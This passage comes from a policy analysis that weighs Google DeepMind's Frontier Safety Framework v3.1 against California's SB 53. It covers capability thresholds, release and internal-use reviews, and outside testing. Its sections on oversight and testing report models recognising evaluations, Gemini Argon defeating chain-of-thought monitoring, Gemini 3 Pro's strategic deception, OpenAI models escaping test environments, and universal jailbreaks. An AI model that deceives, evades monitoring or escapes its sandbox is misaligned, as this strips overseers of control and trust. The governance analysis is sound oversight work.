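Another problem is that TCLs are for harm that is significant but not severe, while evasion counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only when it threatens mass casualties or a very large loss of property. Google says misalignment risks may begin at the Stealth TCL and may become severe at the machine learning R&D CCLs. There is some logic to this, because a model that can automate AI research could help build more powerful successors, and people might become unable to keep up with them.

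This approach is weak because it assumes that severe loss of control arrives together with research ability. A model that is excellent at hacking and concealment but mediocre at research could escape its developer's control and cripple a power network without accelerating AI progress. That model would reach the Stealth TCL and perhaps the cyber CCL, but no CCL would address its escape from control.

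Google used to have two thresholds for misalignment, "Instrumental Reasoning" levels 1 and 2, and Stelling and colleagues noted that it was the only company with tiered thresholds for this risk. (Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal.) Level 2 was for models whose reasoning people could no longer reliably monitor. Version 3.1 replaced these illustrative levels with a single TCL that has its own process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This makes Google's commitment firmer, but the FSF no longer includes a threshold for when monitoring a model's reasoning would stop being enough.

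### An attack that kills 60 people

The undefined words matter most when an incident is only slightly larger than California's minimum. Suppose four people with little money and some training in chemistry use a Gemini model to make a toxic gas. The model corrects their mistakes at every stage, giving advice they could not have found elsewhere. They release the gas in a railway station, and 60 people die.

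SB 53 is easy to apply to a hypothetical case in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, more than 50 people die in a single incident, and the exception for public information does not apply. If the danger was foreseeable and material, it counts as a catastrophic risk.

In the same case, the attackers had few resources and gained uplift, as Google's text requires, but the FSF does not specify whether 60 deaths are "severe" or "significant" harm. The GovAI author criticizes the CBRN levels for the same ambiguity. If the deaths are severe, a model with this ability is at the CCL, and Google must prepare a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards have made the severe risk acceptable. If they are significant, the model is only at the TCL, which does not require a safety case.

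Other companies' definitions suggest that an incident causing sixty deaths would belong in the lower tier. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI has used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Sixty deaths would not meet either company's threshold. If Google uses "severe" in a similar way, then much of its coverage of California's definition depends on the CBRN TCL, which did not exist until April 2026.

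It is also unclear whether "severe" in the CCL describes the attack itself or the "additional expected harm". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If the model raised the chance of this attack in a given year from 1% to 3%, the additional expected harm would be 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 deaths. If "severe" describes that figure, the scenario falls far below the CCL. If it describes the attack, which seems the more natural reading, the answer depends on whether Google considers 60 deaths severe.

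The CBRN TCL avoids this difficulty because it refers to a "material risk" of attacks, the same term SB 53 uses. The GovAI author writes that the two CBRN levels differ only in the degree of harm, but they also differ in how they treat probability. California's definition is also incomplete, because it specifies the size of the harm but not how likely the harm must be for the risk to be material.

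The gap is larger for cyberattacks. If a criminal ordered a model to shut down a group of hospitals and left it to work alone, and 60 patients died, SB 53 would cover the attack. Google's only cyber level requires harm at severe scale. If Google regards 60 deaths as significant rather than severe, a model with this ability might reach no level, and Google considers the risk from a model that reaches no level acceptable.

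Google could reply that a model able to help one such criminal would help many, so the expected harm from all their attacks together would be severe. This is a good argument if Google adds up the harm across attacks, and its level could then be stricter in some cases than SB 53's threshold, which applies to a single incident. But the FSF does not say that Google does this.

### Does the law require numbers?

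Element 2 does not explicitly require numerical thresholds. It refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the Legislature included no numbers here, though it did in many other parts of the act. A company only has to describe its approach, and Google does so at some length.

The purpose of the thresholds supports a stricter reading. A developer has to use them to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the act defines partly with numbers. If Google privately reserved "severe" for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, its cyber threshold would cover only events much rarer than those the Legislature described. Google would then have defined a threshold that missed part of the risk it was supposed to identify.

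The Legislature's findings, which AGORA reproduces with the act, give this reading some support. Lawmakers wrote that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. A threshold that depends on an undefined word is not very objective. But findings explain why a legislature acted and do not normally create duties, and element 2 does not require companies to define their terms.

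The better view is that Google may leave out figures, but its thresholds must still address the whole of the statutory risk. If so, the vague wording of the CBRN levels is probably lawful, because the two tiers together cover any harm that is at least significant, and 60 deaths would surely qualify. The cyber level is more open to challenge because it has no lower tier.

Google may have good reasons to keep its test thresholds flexible, because a fixed score could soon become meaningless as evaluations go out of date. Those reasons do not apply to a harm threshold measured in deaths or dollars. Google could remove most of the doubt without publishing any test scores by stating that it treats any incident on California's scale as at least significant and by adding a TCL for cyberattacks.

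### How outsiders score the thresholds

Outside researchers have graded Google's framework against standards more demanding than element 2. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and marked a company down for writing that it "may" do something.

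Google scored 20% overall, fifth among the twelve. Anthropic led with 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that deals with thresholds, Google scored 21%, against a median of 17% and a top score of 28% for OpenAI. The scores on individual criteria show where Google gained and lost:

| What the criterion asks for | Google's score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
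| A statement, at least in words, of the most risk the company will accept | 10% | 75% |
| Probabilities attached to that statement | 0% | 10% |
| Thresholds defined in words for every risk | 25% | 50% |
| Thresholds defined in numbers for every risk | 10% | 25% |
| Attention to outside changes that affect the level of risk | 50% | 50% |

Google scored 10% for accepted risk because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. Meta scored highest because it described specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google did better on outside changes, partly because it uses its own progress in speeding up AI research as evidence.

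These scores are for an older version of the framework. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote match version 3.0, in which the CBRN and cyber CCLs still had a recommended security level of 2. They criticised Google for having only one threshold per risk outside misalignment, and the new CBRN TCL partly addresses this criticism. Version 3.1 might therefore score above 25% for thresholds defined in words. There is little reason to score it higher on accepted risk, because it still does not define "severe".

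The low percentages are measured against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, and no company scored above 0% for fully quantifying the risk it accepts. The researchers assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, without judging whether it is a good one, so a company could score well by publishing precise thresholds that were far too high.

The Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in six areas. Google DeepMind received a C overall, scoring 2.01 out of 4.3, and a C for its safety framework. Anthropic's framework received a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Meta's a C-. Independent experts graded the frameworks on four indicators: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. For the second, they assessed whether a company turns its risk tolerance into "concrete,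 measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses".

The Future of Life Institute advised Google to make its thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered", and gave OpenAI and Meta much the same advice. It found that thresholds across the industry are rarely quantitative, so the public has little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, almost seven weeks after version 3.1 appeared. The advice about tiers still applies to Google's cyber and manipulation levels, because version 3.1 added TCLs only for CBRN weapons and misalignment.

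The two assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel decided the grades. The assessments' agreement that Google's thresholds are hard to measure is therefore weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. Neither assessment tests compliance with SB 53. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant legal provisions as background, but told them to use their own judgement and did not make the law a grading standard.

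## How does Google decide that a model may be released or used internally?

Google tests a model against its capability levels, adds safeguards if the model has reached one, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google treats a model that has reached no level as acceptable without further argument. For any other model, the FSF lists factors for Google's staff to weigh but sets no maximum risk. The process is fairly complete for public releases but has larger gaps for internal use, because Google requires some safeguards only when it gives a model to outsiders.

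Three elements of SB 53 are relevant to these decisions. Element 3 concerns safeguards. Element 4 concerns reviewing those safeguards and the test results when a developer decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Element 10 concerns internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

### From the first test to the release decision

Version 3.1 divides the process into five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance determination. Suppose Google trains a new flagship model that is good enough at chemistry and biology to reach the CBRN CCL, the level at which it could help people with modest resources cause severe harm.

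Google DeepMind does most of the first step before the model exists. It uses its internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research to work out which dangers could be significant or severe. It has chosen four domains (CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and machine learning R&D with misalignment) and developed scenarios and levels for each. This step depends on judgement, because if Google's experts have overlooked a route to a weapon, the later tests will probably miss it too.

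In the second step, Google assesses the model's inherent risk, meaning the risk it would pose without safeguards. Because this is a new frontier model, Google must run a critical capability assessment, its full test, before the first external release. In this example, the model crosses the alert threshold in the early tests, so Google must analyse how close the model is to the CCL, involving outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. In further tests, amateurs using the model produce workable plans far more often than amateurs using a search engine, so Google concludes that the model has reached the CCL.

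Another team might have read the same results differently, because some testers will have done well and others badly. Google has published no score that would determine which reading is correct, and it admits in the FSF that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

The third step is to apply two kinds of safeguards. Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft and tampering, and for this CCL Google recommends its Security Level 2+. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get out of the model. Google can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, suspend accounts, verify users, pay outsiders who find flaws, and fix jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Google lists these as measures it "may include", so none is compulsory. Google may wait until a model has reached a CCL before choosing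 its safeguards, because it can't always predict what future models will need.

In the fourth step, Google tests the safeguards and prepares a residual risk assessment, which covers the risk that remains with them in place. Staff can consider how well the safeguards work, how likely people are to misuse the model or get around its safeguards, how widely Google will release it, what rival models offer, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. Because the model has reached a CCL, Google must also produce a safety case.

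A safety case has to account for attackers who keep trying. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that testers get a dangerous answer past the safeguards in 0.4% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87%. If Google suspends the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 8%. Google therefore has to show that it would catch the attacker quickly and that the attacker couldn't just open another account. Testing can support both claims, but they also depend on assumptions about how determined attackers behave.

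In the last step before a release, what Google calls "the appropriate governance function" reviews the residual risk assessment and the safety case. To accept the risk, Google must conclude that the deployment mitigations have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level and that the weights are secure enough. It can accept less than the recommended security level if it judges the existing protection adequate. After the release, Google keeps monitoring the model, and the same reviewers examine any material update to the safety case.

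Google does not identify those reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a GovAI author, criticizes Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also never states how much added risk it would accept. One reviewer might tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, while another might accept no more than 1 in a million. Both could follow the FSF faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

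Even so, Google has described an approach to element 3 and to the part of element 4 that concerns deployment. The approach links test results to safeguards and requires a review of both before Google publicly releases a model that has reached a capability level. Its weakness is that the description does little to constrain the outcome.

### What Google found in its Gemini models

In February 2026, for example, when version 3.0 of the framework was still in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms and policies. Google kept its safeguards active.

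The model card Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, gives results for every level in version 3.1:

| Level | Result for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|
| CBRN TCL | Not reached |
| CBRN CCL | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Cyber CCL | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Harmful manipulation CCL | Below the alert threshold |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Not reached |
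| Machine learning R&D CCLs | Below the alert threshold |

Of the results that Google explains in the card, the CBRN result came closest to reaching a CCL. Google asked experts to try to get help from the model with two attack scenarios. The model gave them a modest advantage over what they could find on the web, and some got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google decided that the model was below the CCL because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

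This reasoning fits the CCL, which concerns people with low to medium resources, because an amateur might not know how to steer the model. But a model that helps only skilled users could still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and Google's finding does not rule this out.

Two of the card's results are also puzzling when read together. Google ruled out the CBRN TCL "with reasonable confidence" because the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete its priority scenarios. Yet in the next row, Google reports that some experts got usable information for all of both scenarios. Since the alert threshold is supposed to be only slightly below the CCL, a model should reach the TCL first. Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels or set the alert threshold very cautiously, but the card doesn't include an explanation.

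Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. The model had not reached a critical capability level (CCL), but crossing an alert threshold calls for a response plan, and most response plans involve safeguards. The early-warning system seems to have worked as Google intended, since Google strengthened protections before the model reached a CCL.

Google did much less for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card from September, reports no meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains in the FSF's domains since 3.7 Flash. Google relied on the earlier results and concluded that the new model was unlikely to have reached any level. The card also advertises improvements in software engineering, a skill closely related to both cyberattacks and AI research. These improvements may well have been too small to matter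 for safety, but the card contains no measurements that would let a reader check.

Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and first gave it only to a group of trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google planned to extend access to paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, and to keep adjusting the guardrails as early testers gave feedback. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page dates the current Argon card to 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, separately assesses the CBRN CCL and TCL.

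The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the safety report is 217 pages long and that the card's summary of frontier risks "cannot rule out various thresholds". This does not mean that Argon has definitely reached a CCL, but it is a weaker assurance than Google gave for Gemini 3.7 Flash, when it said it could rule out both CBRN levels with reasonable confidence. Thezvi judges Argon "not so dangerous" as to raise major alarms, but finds many of the scores in the report impossible to interpret.

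Google's rules for accepting risk in the FSF cover a model whose assessment indicates that it has reached a level and a model whose assessment indicates that it has not. They don't cover a model for which the evidence is inconclusive and Google "cannot rule out" that it has reached the level. The one exception is the Stealth TCL, whose definition includes being unable to rule out a loss of human control. For a CBRN or cyber CCL, the cautious course would be to treat an inconclusive result as if the model had reached the level and to write a safety case. The FSF allows this, but Google has not committed to it.

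### Internal use

Google's requirements for a model depend on what Google plans to do with it. The table shows what Google must judge acceptable in each case. "Security" means protection of the weights, and "deployment" means the safeguards against misuse or misaligned behaviour.

| What the model has reached | Further development | Ordinary internal use | High-risk internal deployment | External release |
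|---|---|---|---|---|
| No level | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| A CBRN, cyber or manipulation level | Security | Security | Security | Security and deployment |
| The Stealth TCL or a machine learning R&D CCL | Security | Security | Security and deployment | Security and deployment |

An internal deployment is high-risk when Google's employees use a model in ways that could enable severe threat scenarios. Google DeepMind's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research.

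Google treats the domains differently because their harms can arise in different places. A terrorist outside Google needs access to the model, so safeguards against terrorists matter most when Google releases it. A misaligned model could do damage while only Google's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the research it is helping with. Google recognises that an employee could misuse a model too, but considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now.

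Element 4 instead applies to "extensive" internal use. The statute doesn't define the word, but it naturally refers to how much a company uses a model, while Google's category depends on what the model is used for. Version 3.0 of the FSF was closer to the statute because it referred to "large scale" internal deployment. The newer category is better in one respect, because it would cover a team of five that used a model to automate AI research, which might not count as extensive use. But several kinds of internal use that the statute may cover now fall outside Google's category.

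According to The Indian Express, Google's engineers have used Argon for daily work such as debugging, moving large bodies of code and designing algorithms. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied memory savings across Google's data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes. This looks like extensive use. It would also be high-risk if Google thinks that agents able to change software across its data centres could enable a severe threat. If Google decides that they could not, it doesn't have to review the deployment safeguards, even for a model that has reached the Stealth TCL.

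Google's staff may also use a model that has reached only a misuse level. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said the company would release Argon "without cyber guardrails" to trusted defenders and its internal teams. This makes sense because a security team can't test its defences properly with a model that refuses to discuss attacks. If such a model had reached only the cyber CCL, Google would have to secure its weights, but the FSF would not require a review of deployment safeguards for internal use. This would be true even if the team were building internal security infrastructure, one of Google's own examples of a high-risk deployment.

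Background checks would reduce the chance that an employee misused the unguarded model, but they would not stop the model from launching an attack on its own. Element 10 covers internal use in general, so Google's approach to misuse levels leaves out part of the risk that the statute describes. Google would presumably answer that the Stealth TCL deals with models that act against people's wishes. Relying on the Stealth TCL for this risk is reasonable only if a model always reaches that TCL before it can do serious damage on its own.

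The deployment review also doesn't cover development. Hindustan Times mentions that OpenAI's models got out of their testing environment and accessed platforms on the open internet. Testing an unreleased model is part of development, so a similar accident at Google could happen while the FSF requires only security for the weights. Google might have good protections around its tests anyway, and it says it applies mitigations during training and development, but the FSF doesn't require a review of those protections before development continues.

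It is also hard to say where development ends and internal use begins. A company might use one model to write training data for its successor, or to run the successor's safety tests. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list both among the "privileged tasks" that can shape a developer's research or infrastructure. They warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put weaknesses into code or poison a successor's training data. These tasks are internal uses in the ordinary sense. Google could count them as high-risk internal deployments, but its two examples don't show whether it does.

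Google commits to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, but sets no equivalent deadline for internal use. It says it runs its risk management process "as appropriate" throughout development. If Google kept a model in-house for a year, its staff could come to rely on it before anyone had run the full assessment. The review for high-risk internal deployments might not prevent this, because it applies only to models that have reached a relevant capability level, and Google needs some kind of test to identify them.

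Google's evidence of how much its models have sped up its own AI research is only a partial answer, because it appears after staff have started using the model. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, by contrast, set aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before it made Claude Mythos Preview widely available inside the company. A day is short, but the check came before wide internal use, the point that element 4 covers.

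### Circumventing oversight

Google's text most closely matches element 10 where it covers the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Stealth TCL refers to a model's ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms", almost the same words as the statute. Once a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind promises to periodically assess the misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal deployments. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

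Google can accept the risk if it shows that its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the "propensities" needed to cause significant harm through misalignment. In the second case, the model might be able to escape oversight, and Google would be relying on it having no tendency to try.

Evidence about a model's propensities is hard to trust if the model can tell when people are testing it. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise a testing environment but couldn't get past the restrictions there. thezvi reports that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated, but says the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. A model might behave well in a test because it is well aligned or because it has recognised the test. The FSF does not specify how Google would distinguish between these before relying on a model's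 propensities.

Monitoring the chain of thought also has limits. In the same review, thezvi writes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to do so. Doing this makes it worse at hard tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because sabotaging a research programme unnoticed would be a hard task. Google still needs other defences, and its Argon report has a section on "AI control", measures meant to limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.

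Outsiders have few ways to check how well Google's approach to misalignment works. Google sends summaries of its internal-risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, and the evaluator METR has studied Google's internal models alongside those of three other companies. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more, including the share of changes to their training pipelines that a human expert reviews. That figure would help show whether people are supervising the model's work or mostly just approving it.

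### Low-risk releases, rival models and proportionality

Three clauses in the FSF make the process easier to satisfy. The first lets Google skip the critical capability assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. Google must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. The exemption is practical because a company learns a great deal from early testers, a full assessment of every trial version would be slow and expensive, and a small group of known testers is much easier to supervise than a large user base.

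However, the glossary defines a low-risk external deployment as a small, private release to particular groups or organisations. It does not mention what the model can do or whether its safeguards are on. Giving a hacking model without safeguards to a few dozen security companies could therefore count as low-risk because the group is small. An intruder who got into one of those companies could use the model too. Google's reviewers would have to consider such dangers when they judged the remaining risk, but without knowing how capable the model was. Google also requires a safety case "where a CCL has been reached", which is difficult to apply when nobody has tested whether the model has reached one.

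SB 53's exemption for early access is narrower than Google's. It covers a release for ordinary testing, but element 4 applies when a trusted customer receives a frontier model to do real work. A small release of that kind could be exempt under Google's framework but count as deployment under the law. Google would still review its safeguards, as element 4 calls for, but it might have no capability assessment to review.

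The second clause allows Google to consider rivals' models when it assesses misuse. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release is less likely to increase the risk materially. This makes sense, because an attacker will probably choose the model that is easiest to misuse, so withholding a better-protected one may prevent little harm. Google does not list rivals' models as a factor for machine learning R&D or misalignment, where the danger comes from what its own model does.

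Every company can make the same argument, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose that the yearly chance of a major CBRN attack is 1% with no capable models on the market and 2% once the first one appears. Four more companies then release similar models, each adding 0.1 percentage points because attackers have another system to try. Each of the four can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have raised the chance to 2.4%. The first company can also point to the other four as a reason not to strengthen its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar risk with internal governance, where a developer might use a competitor's weaker practices to argue that its own need no improvement.

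SB 53 gives Google only limited support here, because its exclusion for information available elsewhere does not cover help that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot. Google could argue that a model that gives attackers nothing they don't already have fails to meet the definition's requirement that it "contribute materially" to a catastrophe. That argument would be stronger for a fifth similar model than for the first, and weaker if rivals later improved their safeguards or withdrew their models.

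In the third clause, Google says that safeguards and their effects should be "proportionate with expected impact of a model's risk, thus balancing safety with innovation". It is uncontroversial that a more dangerous model should have stronger safeguards. But safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. A model that refused every question about pathogens would be useless to vaccine researchers, and one that refused to discuss software flaws would be useless to the people who fix them.

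But "balancing safety with innovation" suggests that a model's value can also count in favour of accepting more risk. Google would receive much of that value, while most of the people harmed in an attack would have had no say in the decision. Because the FSF sets no upper limit on risk, it doesn't rule out Google accepting a level of danger in a very profitable model that it would reject in a less useful one.

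Element 4 refers to the "adequacy" of mitigations and does not mention innovation. Adequacy and proportionality will usually lead to the same decision, but not always. For example, the only reliable safeguard against help with nerve agents might also make a model useless to ordinary chemists. A reviewer applying proportionality might then approve a weaker safeguard, while one applying adequacy would insist on the reliable one or hold back the release.

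## What part do outside assessors play?

Outside experts test some of Google's models for dangerous abilities, but Google's own reviewers decide what the results mean and whether to release the model. The FSF allows Google to bring in outside experts when it sees a need but doesn't require it to.

SB 53 does not require an audit. Element 5 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check whether its safeguards work. When it releases a model, it must also summarise in its transparency report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

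### How the audit duty disappeared

California's lawmakers twice considered stronger requirements for outside assessment. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, "subject to third-party auditing", according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 53 also required audits for part of its time in the Legislature. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (26 August 2025) still described the bill as requiring developers to keep audit reports for five years. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement soon afterwards. The only five-year rule in section 22757.12 as enacted concerns redacted information. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the narrower bill as "very light-touch".

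This went against part of the advice Newsom had commissioned. His working group wrote that transparency alone was insufficient and that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes that passage in a paper against using SB 53 as a model for federal law. The group argues that without outside verification the state will learn of violations only from journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and will probably act only in egregious cases. Although the group was making a case against the law, it is right that verification is missing, since almost nobody outside Google can check whether its staff ran a test properly, even though the FSF is public.

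Because the Legislature deleted an audit requirement from the bill, a court is unlikely to read one into element 5's duty to describe an approach.

### What Google writes about outsiders

Google DeepMind mentions outsiders at several points in version 3.1, usually in half a sentence:

| Stage | Google's words | What outsiders would do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approach | "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties" | Help to inform and guide the approach |
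| Identifying risks | "relevant external research" | Nothing directly; Google reads their work |
| Judging how close a model is to a TCL | "internal and external experts as needed" | Help to assess the model and analyse the risk |
| Responding when a model reaches an alert threshold | "internal and external experts as needed" | The same, for a CCL |
| Further analysis of a model | "external evaluations", reviewed "as appropriate" | Supply results |
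| Development and deployment generally | "we may engage relevant external actors, including governments" | Inform Google's practices |
| Building safeguards | "bug bounties", among measures Google "may include" | Look for flaws in return for a reward |
| Reviewing the framework | "information shared through industry forums", used "as necessary" | Share what they know |
| A model at a CCL poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | Receive information |

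Google adds that it "may also consider" sharing information with other outside organisations. The sentence about involving external parties was already in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which predates SB 53, so Google didn't write it in response to the enacted law. The words "where required" have no effect in California, because SB 53 doesn't require outside assessments.

Most of these phrases leave the decision to Google. A company that never consults anyone because it trusts its own staff could publish Google's sentences about experts and be following them, and so could a company that gives five laboratories a month with every new model. A reader of the FSF can't tell which of the two Google resembles more.

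The GovAI author makes much the same complaint in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google doesn't explain what role outside experts would have or what information they would receive, and the author concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. Anthropic has been more specific and says it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. The author thinks Google would strengthen confidence in the FSF by making a similar commitment about when it seeks outside input.

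Google's best defence is that the statute leaves the choice to the developer. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties, but does not specify how many, how often or with what access. Deciding case by case is an approach, and may even be a sensible one, since a company might need far more outside help with nuclear weapons, which its own staff know little about, than with software. The company can then give the details for each model in its transparency report.

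The wording of element 5 is a weak basis for a duty to hire outside evaluators, especially after lawmakers had deleted the audits. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). The Legislature did not include "if at all" in element 5, which could suggest that the element presupposes some use of third parties.

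The defence works reasonably well for the first half of element 5, on assessing risks, because Google names two points at which it may consult experts and says what they would help it judge. It works poorly for the second half, on whether safeguards are effective. Google gives outsiders no part in the residual risk assessment or the safety case, the two documents in which it judges its safeguards. It says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but doesn't say whether the testers are outsiders. The only clear role for outsiders in testing safeguards is in bug bounties, which Google lists as optional. Google's treatment of element 5 is therefore most open to challenge by the Attorney General on the second half.

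### What outsiders found in Gemini

Google's practice has been better than the text of its framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes outside testing in every domain of the framework. Google chose specialist groups for their domain knowledge and experience testing models, and the groups used their own methods. Google's staff then compared the groups' findings with their own and considered them when deciding whether the model had reached a critical capability level (CCL).

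| Domain | What outsiders tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Help with attack scenarios | Saved time for technically trained users; little or even negative value for others |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four grades |
| Cyberattacks | Realistic attack tasks | Faster than human baselines on some tasks, weaker on hard ones |
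| Harmful manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy | A low rate of overtly harmful answers |
| Machine learning R&D | Sabotage of AI research | More capable than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent in complex sabotage |
| Misalignment | Deception, scheming and sabotage | A substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances |

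The chemical and biological exercise is directly relevant to Google's corresponding CCL, which concerns people with few resources. Its finding that amateurs got worse results with the model than without it suggests that the model is some way from enabling them to commit mass murder. The manipulation test is less relevant because it measured how often the model gave harmful answers, while the corresponding CCL concerns whether the model can change what people believe and do. Google covered that question in its own study of 610 people and called the outside results a "useful complement".

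The finding on deception is the most uncomfortable one for Google. Its experts accepted that Gemini 3 Pro might occasionally deceive people in real use, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. That argument was reasonable for a model with weak abilities in those areas, but it would not apply to one that had reached the Stealth TCL. An outside report of strategic deception would also make it harder for Google to accept such a model on the ground that it lacks harmful tendencies, although lying about a finished task is much less serious than undermining human control.

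Google concluded that the outside work "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". Agreement between two teams using different methods supports that conclusion, but Google selected the testers, summarised their findings, and hasn't published their reports alongside its own.

The testers also worked on an earlier version of the model, but this probably made little difference, because Google found no material change in capability between that version and the released one. Other conditions could matter more, but in its account of the external testing, Google doesn't say how long the groups had, whether it switched off safeguards for them, or whether they could read the model's chain of thought. A group with two days and a model that refuses most questions will learn much less than a determined attacker could.

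The tests mostly measured what the model could do or tended to do. Google treated the results as a baseline and expected safety to improve as it added further mitigations, so readers can learn little from them about the finished safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe outside testing of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

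### Who the testers were

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google calls the safety testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell even how many there were. Zvi, the blogger who later reviewed the Argon report, found this disappointing and pointed out that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, had already noted in its entry on Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google mentioned "external raters" who tried to find problems in the Gemini app but didn't name them.

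Google named Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised laboratory trial. Novices attempted tasks from a biological threat scenario, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. A trial like this can test whether people have the manual skill to follow instructions, which written questions can't. From the preliminary results and its other tests, Google found no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would give novices enough help to cause severe harm. But the trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Frontier Model Forum, which Google helped found, coordinated and partly funded it.

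A month after the report, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that had tested its models, including Gemini 3. Apollo is known for studying deception by AI models and Dreadnode for testing models' hacking skills, so they may have produced some of the findings above, but Google didn't link them to those findings.

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon has a section on independent external testing, and its chapter on CBRN weapons has another. The report covers Google's work with "other third parties" separately. Google has also become more open about government testing. In April 2025 Fortune reported that the company would not say directly whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to American or British government evaluators. With Argon, Google announced that it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary process for access to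 models before release, according to The Indian Express. Google did not say in that statement what the government's testers concluded or whether they could have delayed the release.

### METR's study of four companies

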